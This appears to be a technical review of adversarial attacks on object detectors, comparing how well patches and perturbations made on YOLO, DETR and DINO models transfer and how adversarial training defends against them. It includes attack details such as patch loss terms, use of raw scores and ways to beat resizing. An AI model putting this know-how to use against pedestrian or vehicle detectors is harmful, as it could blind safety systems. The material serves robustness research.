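Each patch starts as random noise, 256 pixels square. The attack pastes it onto people in the INRIA Person dataset, a set of photographs of pedestrians, and adjusts its pixels over 100 passes to minimise

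$$L = \lambda_s L_s + \lambda_v L_v + \lambda_m L_m$$

The term L_s penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, L_v penalises invalid colour values, and the λ weights set the relative weight of the terms. L_m is the highest score the detector gives to any box. This is the objectness score for YOLOv7 and the class score for most of the others. YOLOv10 has two output heads during training, so its L_m adds the highest score from each. Minimising L lowers the score of the most confident detection until another detection scores higher, then lowers that one too.

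The attack uses raw scores, before the sigmoid turns them into probabilities. At a raw score of 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99, the sigmoid's slope is only about 0.01, so a loss based on probabilities would give the attacker about a hundredth of the gradient on the most confident boxes. Random changes in size, rotation, perspective and colour during optimisation keep the patch from depending on one exact placement.

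In the tests, Bayer and colleagues put every patch at the centre of the person's true box, with sides 0.75 times the length of the box's shorter side. On a person 100 pixels wide and 250 tall, the patch is 75 pixels square and covers 22.5% of the box, however large the detector used to make it. The attack can't add noise elsewhere in the image. It is less clear that the patches were equally well optimised, since 100 passes may be enough for one network and too few for another.

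A patch in the middle of a person also hides part of that person, so some of the drop in detection scores comes from occlusion. To measure this, Bayer and colleagues covered the same area with various shades of grey and with random noise. Noise patches barely affected scores on INRIA but lowered them more on COCO, probably because its scenes are more complex. Mid-grey patches lowered the scores of all detectors. Bayer and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training, which often uses the same grey to pad images, so a single grey patch would be a poor control.

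Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, later used patches in 11 shades. They put them on about half the people in COCO images and added some at random positions, and YOLOv10b's average precision for people fell from 59% to 52%. Those patches were half as wide as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. The 2024 patches cover 2.25 times as much of each person, so occlusion probably lowered precision more in the 2024 tests. Occlusion doesn't favour any source model, however, because all 280 patches hide the same area.

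### Larger sources, with exceptions

Within a family, patches made on larger models usually did more damage to other detectors. The most effective patches came from the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models. Patches from YOLOv8-n and YOLOv8-s transferred poorly, as expected from the models' small size, but so did patches from the YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR families as a whole. A larger model did not always produce better patches than a smaller one from another family, and Bayer and colleagues name YOLOv7-e6e, the largest YOLOv7 model, as an exception.

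The poor transfer from YOLO-NAS probably has little to do with size. Patches from almost every other family worked better against YOLO-NAS than its own patches did, and the same was true of RT-DETR. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it, so the optimisation must have failed to find good patches on these two families. Their patches transferred badly because they were weak even against the models they were made on, and the two small YOLOv8 models may have had the same problem.

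At least for YOLOv8-s, the result wasn't bad luck in a single run, since its ten patches look much alike. Bayer and colleagues ran all 280 patches through an image classifier and plotted the resulting features so that similar patches lay close together. The patches clustered by family, and those from YOLOv8-s and RT-DETR lay furthest from the centre.

Other attacks have used transformers to make strong patches. In *AdvSerial* (2026), patches made on Deformable DETR, another transformer detector, succeeded about 74% of the time against YOLO models, while YOLO patches succeeded 16% to 62% of the time against Deformable DETR. Results for Faster R-CNN also disagree. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) reports that YOLO patches transferred effectively to Faster R-CNN, but *AdvSerial* measured success rates of only 4% to 30%. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian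 Detection Models* (2026) found strong transfer in both directions. How well patches made on a given detector transfer evidently depends on how the attacker optimises them.

YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 were the most resistant targets for patches from other families, provided the network was large enough. Bayer and colleagues call their measure the "relative mAP drop" but describe it as clean mAP minus patched mAP, which is a loss in points. Large detectors start with a higher clean mAP and can lose more points, so this measure, if anything, understates their resistance. This doesn't affect comparisons between patch sources, because they use the same target.

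The ranking of sources was much the same on COCO, although all the patches came from INRIA photographs. The ranking of targets changed more, with YOLOv7 models much more sensitive to the patches on COCO than on INRIA.

The effect of detector size is hard to quantify because the results are mainly heat maps, with no fitted relation between parameter count and transfer. Release year and training methods also vary between detector families. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a study of patches on traffic lights, found YOLOv7 slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8 and attributed this to YOLOv8's better augmentation and stronger regularisation, not its size. The attack also differed, since patches made on YOLOv10 had to suppress two heads at once, which may have made them more general. Some of the transfer may come from shared training data, because all 28 detectors were trained on COCO.

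### Five sizes of YOLOv5

An older study, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022), gives numbers for five sizes of one detector family, YOLOv5 n, s, m, l and x. The researchers used patches to hide aircraft in aerial photographs from these five detectors and five others. They put the patches either on the aircraft or beside it, and made the patches on the aircraft at two resolutions. Patches at both resolutions cover the same share of the aircraft, but the higher resolution gives the attacker more pixels to optimise.

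The table averages their results over the five target detectors outside the YOLOv5 family: YOLOv2, YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN, SSD and one based on Swin Transformer. It gives the average precision left after the attack, counting the detections on clean images as 100%, so a lower figure means a stronger patch.

| Patch made on | On the aircraft, 50 pixels | On the aircraft, 150 pixels | Beside the aircraft |
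|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n | 62.2% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| YOLOv5s | 50.0% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| YOLOv5m | 52.0% | 50.7% | 53.0% |
| YOLOv5l | 51.8% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| YOLOv5x | 50.8% | 57.4% | 54.5% |

In the first column, the patch from YOLOv5n, the smallest model, was by far the worst, which seems to support the size claim. But that patch was weak even against YOLOv5n itself, which kept 83.9% of its average precision, compared with about 78% under patches from the four larger models. At 150 pixels, the YOLOv5n patch improved by almost 8 points, and the YOLOv5x patch became the worst. For patches beside the aircraft, the results for all five source models were within 3 points of each other.

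These results show no steady trend with detector size. They also show how the result from one badly optimised patch can be mistaken for an effect of size. Lian and colleagues show only one patch per detector for each method, so differences of a few points may be chance. Bayer and colleagues used ten patches per detector, which makes chance differences less likely but doesn't help if the optimisation fails every time on a particular model.

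The benefit of a larger detector also depended on the patch's position. With patches made on Faster R-CNN and placed on the aircraft, YOLOv5n scored 84.6% and YOLOv5x scored 84.8%. With the patches beside the aircraft, they scored 56.7% and 74.2%. Every YOLOv5 model scored about 95% or more with random-noise patches on the aircraft, so occlusion explains little of the damage done by adversarial patches placed there.

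### Why a larger source might help

*CBA* (2023), another study of aerial detection, compares making a patch to training a network, because the photographs, the source model and the optimiser all shape the patch. Its patch made on YOLOv2 transferred poorly to other detectors, and it suggests that a patch trained on a weak detector can fool only that detector.

The same idea could apply to size. A small model may recognise a person by a few cues, which a patch made on it can cancel without affecting much else. If a large model uses more cues, including many that other detectors share, a patch made on it has to cancel more of them and should transfer better. Neither *CBA* nor Bayer and colleagues tested this hypothesis, and Lian and colleagues' results fit it poorly. Their 50-pixel patch made on YOLOv2 left YOLOv5x with 78.4% of its average precision, and the one made on YOLOv5m left it with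 78.3%.

A proper test would first make patches equally effective against their source models, then compare how well they transfer. This would distinguish patches that are specific to one model from patches that are simply weak.

### Patch tests from 2026

Making patches on many detectors is slow, which may be one reason few studies vary the size of the source detector. In the 2026 study by Bayer and colleagues, optimising one patch on YOLOv10b with 150 passes took about 3.5 hours on a high-end consumer graphics card. At that speed, 280 patches with 100 passes each would take about 650 hours. The same study tested its patches on 21 detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLO12, but reports only averages over all of them.

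*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the same Fraunhofer institute, does compare target detectors of different sizes. It covers the clothes of computer-rendered people with a camouflage-like pattern optimised on YOLOv10b, then measures how far each detector's average precision falls below its score on unoptimised patterns in the same colours. The large YOLOv9e lost the least, 18 points, and YOLOv10s and YOLOv9s lost the most, 51 and 50. But the smallest YOLO12 model, YOLOv12n, had the second-smallest loss, 27 points.

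The study attributes this to small models' low starting scores, which were about 20 points below those of the largest models in the same family. For example, if YOLOv9e started at 90% and YOLOv12n at 70%, they would lose 20% and 39% of their starting scores. Size therefore protects the target here more than the raw losses suggest. But the experiment used only one source model, so it can't show whether larger sources make better patterns.

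In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) made a separate patch for each of 11 models, with full access to its weights. They counted an attack as successful only on images where the model still detected the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size, which removes most of the effect of occlusion. Two of the models were the Tiny and Base versions of Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description. The attack succeeded on 63.6% of images for Tiny (172 million parameters) and 54.9% for Base (233 million). On street scenes not used to make the patches, the rates were 62.1% and 40.2%.

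Base, the larger version, failed less often than Tiny, but its failures were harder to notice. On the first set of images, Base returned a box in the wrong place in 46% of its failures, compared with 22% for Tiny. In the remaining failures, the model returned no box, which is easier for the rest of a system to detect.

Two models are too few to establish a trend, and in Liang and colleagues' other results, detectors of equal size differed widely. YOLO11s and YOLO26s both have 9.5 million parameters, yet on the street scenes the attack succeeded 86.1% of the time against YOLO11s and 38.7% against YOLO26s.

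Any comparison between detectors has to use patches of equal area. *Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs* (2026), a study of cheating software in online games, found that patches made for YOLO11m also worked on newer YOLO models and that larger patches generally transferred better.

Physical tests and realistic simulations provide less evidence on detector size. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 attacks on 48 detectors in a driving simulator, with the same lighting and camera positions for each attack. It used mostly one version of each detector, so it compares designs rather than sizes. Bayer and colleagues, the Voronoi study, and Liang and colleagues all applied their patterns digitally. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) found that lighting strongly affects how well real patches work and that applying the same changes digitally gives different results. An advantage for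 larger detectors in digital tests may therefore shrink or disappear with printed patches.

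## Large transformer detectors under transferred and direct attacks

Even the largest common YOLO models have only about 100 million parameters. Several detectors built on transformers, networks in which each part of an image can draw on every other part through a mechanism called attention, have more than 200 million, and one has about a billion. How well they hold up depends mostly on whether the attacker has the model's weights. DINO, a transformer detector from 2022, lost between 1% and 40% of its mAP to perturbations made on other detectors when it had a large backbone called Swin-L. With the same backbone, it lost up to 96% to perturbations made on itself. (Despite the name, it is a different model from DINOv2, the family of general-purpose vision models.)

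### Four attacks on seven detectors

The transfer figures come from Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*. They ran seven COCO-trained detectors on the VOC2007 test photographs, counting a box as correct at 50% overlap, and used four published attacks to perturb the images.

Two of the attacks try to make a detector misname objects. CAA, which Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, plans its false labels using which objects tend to appear together, and at what relative positions and sizes. EBAD, from Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, attacks several source models at once and weights their losses so that none dominates:

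$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j}{N\,L_i}$$

Here L_i is the loss of source model i and N is the number of sources. The weights matter because detectors compute their losses on very different scales. In this kind of attack, YOLOv3's loss is nearly 60 times Faster R-CNN's. If the two losses are 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, and each model contributes 30.5 to the total. With a plain sum at ε = 10, the attack succeeded on 91.5% of images against YOLOv3 but only 27.9% against Faster R-CNN. Balancing the losses lowered the YOLOv3 rate to 85.7% and raised the Faster R-CNN rate to 71.1%. Success against RetinaNet, which was not a source, rose from 11.6% to 30.9%.

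EBAD normally adjusts the weights by querying the target's loss a few times. Winter and colleagues let it query only its own source models, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, so its attacks on the other detectors relied entirely on transfer.

OSFD, the most effective of the four attacks, distorts the features that the backbone produces and does not use the boxes or class names (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*). It suppresses the features that correspond to objects and amplifies those around their edges. Detectors with different heads can use similar features, which may be why the attack transfers so well. The fourth attack, PhantomSponges, adds the same perturbation to every image to create phantom boxes, and it removed at most 19% of any detector's mAP.

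The attacks differ in how much they change the image. At the settings in the table below, the largest change to any colour value was 30 levels for EBAD, averaged about 56 for CAA and was 7 for OSFD. The OSFD figure somewhat understates how much that attack changes the image. On a VOC photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, its reported overall distortion works out at about 11 levels per colour value, more than the limit of 7 allows. OSFD also resizes the image, so some of the distortion is probably blur. Within each column of the table, though, every detector faced the same attack.

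| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP (%) | CAA | EBAD | OSFD made on YOLOv3 | OSFD made on Faster R-CNN | OSFD made on Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 75.8 | (92.1) | (74.5) | (91.3) | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | (95.7) | (72.5) | 90.7 | (95.7) | 89.8 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
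| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | (99.4) |
| YOLOX-l | CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

The last five columns give the relative mAP drop in percent, with brackets where the detector was a source. OSFD images made on YOLOv3 reduced YOLOX-l's mAP by 84.3% but DINO's by only 27.3%. DINO's largest drop was 40.2%, from images made on a Mask R-CNN with the small transformer backbone Swin-T.

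### Separate scores for finding and naming

Winter and colleagues use two scores in addition to mAP. The localisation score, AP_loc, is an average precision that treats all classes as one, so it measures only whether the boxes are in the right places. The classification score, CSR, is the share of real objects for which the most confident well-placed box has the right class. Suppose an image contains ten objects, and an attack hides three and makes the detector misclassify two others. If there are no false alarms, AP_loc is 70% and CSR is 50%.

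CSR is not quite as independent of localisation failures as intended, because a hidden object also lowers it. A much larger fall in CSR than in AP_loc indicates mislabelling. For instance, EBAD lowered YOLOv3's CSR by 51.0% and its AP_loc by 19.5%. False alarms lower AP_loc without affecting CSR. OSFD reduced YOLOv3's AP_loc from 79.6% to 5.2%, yet YOLOv3 still located and labelled about a quarter of the objects correctly. Many false boxes scored higher than these correct ones.

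DINO showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Under the OSFD images made on Mask R-CNN, its AP_loc fell by 43.4%, from 89.9% to about 51%, while its CSR fell by 18.5%, from 96.9% to about 79%. DINO still detected and correctly classified about four in five objects, so much of its lost precision must have come from false or misplaced boxes that ranked above the correct ones. This attack would do less harm than the drop in mAP suggests to a system for which missed pedestrians are the main concern, and more to one that brakes for objects that aren't there.

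### Why DINO lost so little

DINO is larger than the other detectors, newer, and more accurate on clean images. It has a transformer in both its backbone and its head, and none of the transferred attacks were generated on it. Any of these factors could explain its resistance, and we can rule out only some of them by comparing the seven detectors.

Winter and colleagues suggest that DINO and YOLOX-l did well partly because no attack used them as source models. That matters for CAA and EBAD, which removed 67% to 96% of their source models' mAP and 4% to 55% of other models' mAP. It explains very little about OSFD, which removed 70% to 97% of the mAP of FCOS, DETR and YOLOX-l, even though they were never source models either.

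A transformer in only the head or only the backbone does not protect a detector either. DETR, which has a transformer head on a ResNet-50 backbone, lost about 90% or more to every version of OSFD. Mask R-CNN, which has a transformer backbone and a conventional head, lost 85.5% and 77.6% to OSFD images made on the two convolutional sources. DINO is the only detector in the test with both a transformer backbone and a transformer head, so the combination might still help.

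In Cai and colleagues' earlier experiments with EBAD, DETR looked robust, as it was the hardest of five targets to attack at every perturbation budget. At ε = 30, with balanced weights and no feedback from the target, the attack succeeded on 29.2% of images against DETR and on 46% to 60% against the four convolutional detectors. But in the 2026 benchmark, EBAD removed 53.9% of DETR's mAP and only 39.0% of that of the convolutional detector FCOS. The earlier test counted a success only when the attack changed one chosen object to one chosen label, whereas mAP is affected by any error on any object. A detector can therefore resist targeted label changes and still lose much of its mAP.

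Shared backbones account for much of the rest. FCOS and DETR use the same ResNet-50 backbone as Faster R-CNN, which was one of the source detectors for CAA and EBAD. They lost 36% to 55% under these attacks, while the three detectors that had other backbones and were not sources for either attack lost 4% to 17%. OSFD images made on Faster R-CNN also did more damage to FCOS and DETR than to any other target. This agrees with *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022), which found that perturbations transferred well between detectors of the same type, and that those made on ResNet-based detectors could attack most others.

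DINO's worst result also looks like an effect of a shared backbone family. Against FCOS, Faster R-CNN, DETR and YOLOX-l, the OSFD images made on Mask R-CNN were little or no better than those made on YOLOv3. Against DINO, the Mask R-CNN images removed 40.2%, compared with 27.3% for the YOLOv3 images. Mask R-CNN's Swin-T and DINO's Swin-L are the smallest and largest standard Swin backbones, so the attack probably exploited features they share. If so, an attacker can use a much smaller model from the same family to make useful perturbations for a large one, although these are far from fully effective.

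The effect of recency is harder to assess. YOLOX-l is fairly modern and nearly matches DINO's clean accuracy, and it resisted CAA and EBAD almost as well, so newer detectors may have some general advantage against older attacks. OSFD removed that advantage for YOLOX-l but not for DINO. Newer detectors also tend to be trained with better methods and more pre-training data, and the benchmark does not vary these factors separately.

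The closest comparison for size is between Mask R-CNN with Swin-T and DINO with Swin-L. OSFD images made on YOLOv3 removed 85.5% of Mask R-CNN's mAP and 27.3% of DINO's. This large gap suggests that size may help, but the two detectors also differ in their heads and training. Testing DINO with Swin backbones of several sizes would settle the question, or at least come much closer. The benchmark also includes no attacks made on its largest detector, so it doesn't show whether perturbations made on very large detectors fool smaller ones.

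### Depth alone: ResNet-50 and ResNet-101

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, though over a much smaller range of sizes. The three Qualcomm researchers attacked six detectors and five instance-segmentation models, which outline each object as well as drawing a box around it. All had been fine-tuned on BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes. Each attack used 40 PGD steps with ε = 16 on the same 1,000 images, so every source model had an equal attack budget.

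Four of the designs appear with both ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 backbones. ResNet-101 has 51 more convolution layers and is otherwise built the same way, so these pairs vary in depth but not width. The table gives the relative mAP drop in each direction.

| Design | Made on ResNet-50, tested on ResNet-101 | Made on ResNet-101, tested on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 75% | 81% |
| RetinaNet | 91% | 91% |
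| Mask R-CNN (segmentation) | 79% | 92% |
| GCNet (segmentation) | 80% | 90% |

Perturbations transfer easily between the smaller and deeper models in both directions. The deeper model loses somewhat less mAP in three of the four pairs, but its extra layers give it little protection, since it still loses 75% of its mAP to images made on the smaller model.

The deeper models also seem to be slightly better sources, as Pham and colleagues found with YOLOv8. Chen and colleagues also included two detectors with transformer backbones, a Faster R-CNN with Swin-T and a RetinaNet with PVT. Perturbations made on these two hurt the ResNet-101 detectors less than the ResNet-50 ones, by at most about 5 percentage points, so the deeper models are marginally tougher targets.

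The effect of source depth depended on the source model's task. Detectors with deeper backbones were no more effective as sources against the two transformer-backed targets. ResNet-50 sources removed 47% to 75% of the targets' mAP, and ResNet-101 sources removed 48% to 70%. Among segmentation sources, the deeper version removed 5 to 11 points more. Larger sources can evidently have an advantage at an equal budget, but it is small and inconsistent even within one experiment.

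Changing the backbone's design affected transfer far more than changing its depth. Adversarial images made on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 removed 92% of the mAP of RetinaNet with the same backbone, but only 47% of the mAP of Faster R-CNN with Swin-T. The perturbation therefore transferred much more easily to a new head than to a new backbone. In the opposite direction, images made on the Swin-T version removed 39% of the ResNet-50 version's mAP.

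A deeper backbone did not protect Faster R-CNN from direct attack. With a perturbation budget of 16 levels, its mAP fell from about 30% to 0.18% with ResNet-50 and 0.17% with ResNet-101. That budget is large and may hide differences that a smaller one would reveal. With ResNet-50, Faster R-CNN lost 38% of its mAP at ε = 4 and 86% at ε = 8. Chen and colleagues used the smaller budgets to test a defence that compares a detector's output with a segmentation model's, and they do not report transfer scores between depths at those budgets.

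### AFOG: a direct attack on twelve transformers

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, attacked much larger models with full access to their weights. Their attack, AFOG, is a form of PGD with one addition. Alongside the perturbation P it learns an attention map A, which strengthens or weakens the perturbation at each point of the image:

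$$x_k = \Pi\left(x + A_k \odot P_k\right)$$

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each value of the perturbation P by the matching value of the attention map A, and the projection Π keeps the result within the budget. The map starts at 1 everywhere. At each step, the attack updates A and P together, using the gradients of the box and class losses. If P would raise a colour value by 6 levels and A is 0.5 at that point, the value rises by 3. If A is 1.5, the product is 9, and a budget of 8 trims it to 8. The map is part of the attack and separate from any attention inside the detector, so AFOG also works on convolutional networks.

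The attention map tends to focus first on the main objects and then spread to their surroundings. AFOG still changes about 97% of pixels, so the noise isn't confined to those regions. Yahn and colleagues found that the map improved the attack by 15.1% on average and by up to 30.6%.

They used ten steps and a budget of 0.031 of the pixel range, or about 8 levels. The average change was close to 4.4 levels for all twelve detectors, unlike in the YOLOv8 experiments, where the noise was unequal. They also tried two variants, AFOG-V, which is meant to make every object vanish, and AFOG-F, which is meant to make the detector report its many low-confidence guesses as real objects. The table gives the remaining mAP on COCO, and the last column gives the relative drop under the most damaging version.

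| Detector | Parameters (millions) | Clean mAP | AFOG | AFOG-V | AFOG-F | Largest relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 39.8 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 90% |
| Deformable DETR | 40.0 | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 97% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 47.6 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 97% |
| AlignDETR | 47.6 | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 97% |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 76.0 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 | 88% |
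| DINO, ViTDet | 108.1 | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 98% |
| DINO, Swin-L | 217.2 | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 96% |
| DETA | 218.8 | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 94% |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 219.0 | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 97% |
| DINO, FocalNet | 228.9 | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 96% |
| DINO, InternImage | 241.0 | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 95% |
| DINO, EVA | 1,037.2 | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 93% |

Across all twelve detectors, size is not clearly related to the largest drop in mAP. The two DETR models, which are among the smaller ones, kept the greatest share of their mAP. The seven DINO models allow a fairer comparison because they differ mainly in the backbone. EVA, the largest of them, lost the smallest share, 93%, compared with 97% for the ResNet-50 version. But ViTDet lost slightly more than the ResNet-50 version, despite having more than twice as many parameters. Even if EVA's smaller loss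 is due to its size, having 22 times as many parameters as the ResNet-50 version raised mAP under attack only from 1.5% to 4.1%, and both are too low to be useful in practice.

The results for plain AFOG alone would overstate these detectors' robustness. DETA kept an mAP of 25.6% under plain AFOG, but only 3.7% when the attack aimed to make objects vanish. AlignDETR fell from 18.1% to 1.4% when the attack aimed to fabricate objects. EVA's apparent lead also shrinks, from 12.2% to 4.1%. The detectors' resistance to plain AFOG depended on the attack's choice of loss, and an attacker with the weights can try another.

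Ten steps is also a short attack, so the remaining scores are upper limits. When AFOG failed, it was usually on the main subject of the image, and in the examples Yahn and colleagues examined, the attention map was focused on the wrong area. AFOG isn't the strongest attack on every model. The older attack TOG reduced YOLOv3's mAP to 0.56%, while AFOG reduced it to 2.28%.

Attacking a large detector takes more computing time. On an A100, a data-centre graphics card, ten attack steps took 1.45 seconds per image for DETR with ResNet-50 and 54 seconds for EVA. The delay may hardly matter to an attacker who prepares images in advance, but this method would be too slow to attack EVA on live video.

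Yahn and colleagues also compared AFOG with attacks that other papers had transferred to DETR with ResNet-50. Five of these left an mAP of 12.7% to 28.6%, compared with 4.1% for AFOG, even though all five had twice AFOG's budget and most used five times as many steps. The transferred attacks were weaker, as expected, but the figures come from different papers and the comparison mixes attacks with different kinds of access. Yahn and colleagues list the 2022 multiple-objective attack, which left 6.0%, as relying on a surrogate model, but in the accompanying text they group it with attacks on the victim itself.

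### Perturbations that resizing removes

Winter and colleagues left AFOG out of their benchmark after testing it on resized images. They attacked DETR directly on VOC2007 with a budget of 30, almost four times the original. DETR's mAP was 13.23% at the image size the attack used, but 66.56% after they resized the same images to their original dimensions. DETR's clean score in the benchmark is 80.3%, so resizing cut the relative drop from about 84% to 17%.

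The likely cause is averaging. Detectors usually enlarge a photograph before processing it, and AFOG computes its perturbation on the enlarged version. If the enlargement doubles the height and width, shrinking the image again averages each block of four pixels into one, so changes of +30, −30, +30 and −30 cancel. Changes with random signs would cancel only partly, leaving noise about half as strong, but the fine pattern that misled the detector would be gone.

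An attacker who can only supply an ordinary image file would therefore get little from AFOG as published. This doesn't show that DETR is robust, because resizing is differentiable. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients through the resizing step and optimise the original pixels directly, much as patch attacks optimise a pattern under random changes of size. Neither group reports trying this with AFOG.

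*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) had already linked transfer to resizing, saying that perturbations from TOG and another attack, UEA, better survive resizing to the target's resolution. But Winter and colleagues later found that TOG transfers poorly even between two implementations of YOLOv3 with the same architecture. TOG cut mAP from 78.72% to 1.88% in the implementation the perturbations were generated on, but only from 75.84% to 59.47% in the other.

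### Weak transfer and an attacker with the weights

The second YOLOv3 lost 22% of its mAP while the first lost 98%, although the second is not meaningfully more robust. In Demontis and colleagues' formula, a transferred attack can fail because the target is insensitive or because the two models' gradients point in different directions, which makes the cosine between them small. For a direct attack the cosine is 1, so only the target's sensitivity matters. If the cosine for a given source is 0.05, the transferred attack does a twentieth of the direct attack's damage, however fragile the target is.

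DINO with Swin-L was tested in both sets of experiments, and its results fit the second explanation. EBAD, with a budget of 30, removed 4.5% of its mAP. OSFD removed up to 40.2% with a budget of 7, and AFOG-V removed 96% with a budget of 8. The comparison is loose because the transfer tests used VOC with a 50% overlap threshold, while the direct tests used COCO, probably with its stricter scoring. The two groups may also have used different trained copies of the model, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Most of DINO's apparent resistance seems to come from its gradients having little in common with those of older detectors.

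That resistance still has some value if the weights are secret, but it has been shown only against the source models and attacks tried so far, and better ones keep appearing. Replacing EBAD with OSFD perturbations generated on YOLOv3 multiplied DINO's loss by six, and generating them on a source model with a related backbone raised it by another 50%. Limited feedback from the target also helps the attacker. With five queries of DETR's loss, Cai and colleagues raised EBAD's success rate against DETR at ε = 30 from 29.2% to 58.8%.

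The transfer results don't show that a detector is safe if anyone can download its weights. Both groups took their detectors from public toolboxes, and an attacker can do the same. Under direct attack, the loss falls from 97% at 48 million parameters to 93% at a billion, and an attack longer than AFOG's ten steps might close that gap.

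## Adversarial training of detectors and its cost

Direct attacks left even a detector with a billion parameters almost useless. Adversarial training gives better protection. In work from 2023, revised in February 2025, Li and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN that keeps an AP50 of 32.2% under an attack that reduces the ordinary version to 0.1%. Their training run took about as much compute as an ordinary one, but only because other researchers had already spent the compute to make the backbone robust. All their backbones were small, though, and the compute needed for a large detector is known only from estimates.

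### Defences that failed against smaller steps

Li and colleagues began by re-testing three earlier adversarial training defences. MTD (2019) trains on perturbations that raise the classification loss or the localisation loss, whichever is larger. CWAT (2021) weights the loss so that common classes don't dominate the attack. AARD (2022) combines ordinary and adversarial training and adds a discriminator, a small network that distinguishes attacked images from clean ones.

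The original tests of these defences used either FGSM or PGD with a step as large as the whole budget. If such an attack starts from the clean image with ε = 8, each colour value can only stay at its original level or end up 8 levels above or below it. With a step of 2, as in Li and colleagues' standard test, each colour value has nine possible levels, so the attack can adjust the perturbation much more finely. The table gives AP50 on PASCAL VOC, first on clean images and then under an attack on the classification loss.

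| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, attacked | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | not tested | not tested |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Plain adversarial training, robust backbone | 58.2 | 25.2 | 69.7 | 32.2 |

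AARD's AP50 under this kind of attack was reported as 41.5% in its original paper. In a test with the released code and weights and the same budget, changing only the step size reduced it to 0.7%, below that of the undefended SSD. AARD's discriminator recognised large perturbations but missed a series of small steps. MTD and CWAT did protect the detector, but no more than plain adversarial training on the ordinary detection loss. They also lowered SSD's clean AP50 by more than 20 points, whereas AARD had appeared to provide robustness while lowering it by less than one point.

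### Starting from a robust backbone

The last row of the table differs from the one above it mainly in the backbone that training started from. The older methods started with a backbone pre-trained on clean ImageNet images and used perturbed images only when training the detector. Li and colleagues argue against this because adversarial training needs a lot of data and detection datasets are small. The VOC training set they used has 16,551 images. They started instead with a ResNet-50 that another group had adversarially trained on ImageNet, then trained the whole detector on perturbed detection images.

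Two further choices keep the backbone from losing its robustness along the way. The backbone learns at a tenth of the rate of the other parts, and the optimiser is AdamW, which many recent detectors use, instead of the older SGD. Li and colleagues varied these choices one at a time on Faster R-CNN:

| Backbone at the start | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 | AP50 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
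| Ordinary, from ImageNet | SGD | full | 44.6 | 15.7 |
| Ordinary, from a trained detector | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Robust | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Robust | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust | AdamW | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Robust | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

With the robust backbone frozen, the detector still reached 30.0% under attack, so most of its robustness came from the ImageNet training. With AdamW at the full learning rate, the detector did little better than one that started from an ordinary backbone, so fine-tuning can evidently destroy the robustness gained in pre-training.

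Longer training on detection images is no substitute for a robust backbone. Li and colleagues extended adversarial training tenfold with an ordinary backbone, and the detector's robustness levelled off well below what the robust backbone gave in a fraction of the time. Doubling the training schedule with the robust backbone also helped little. Clean AP50 rose from 69.7% to 70.1%, while AP50 under attack fell from 32.2% to 31.2%.

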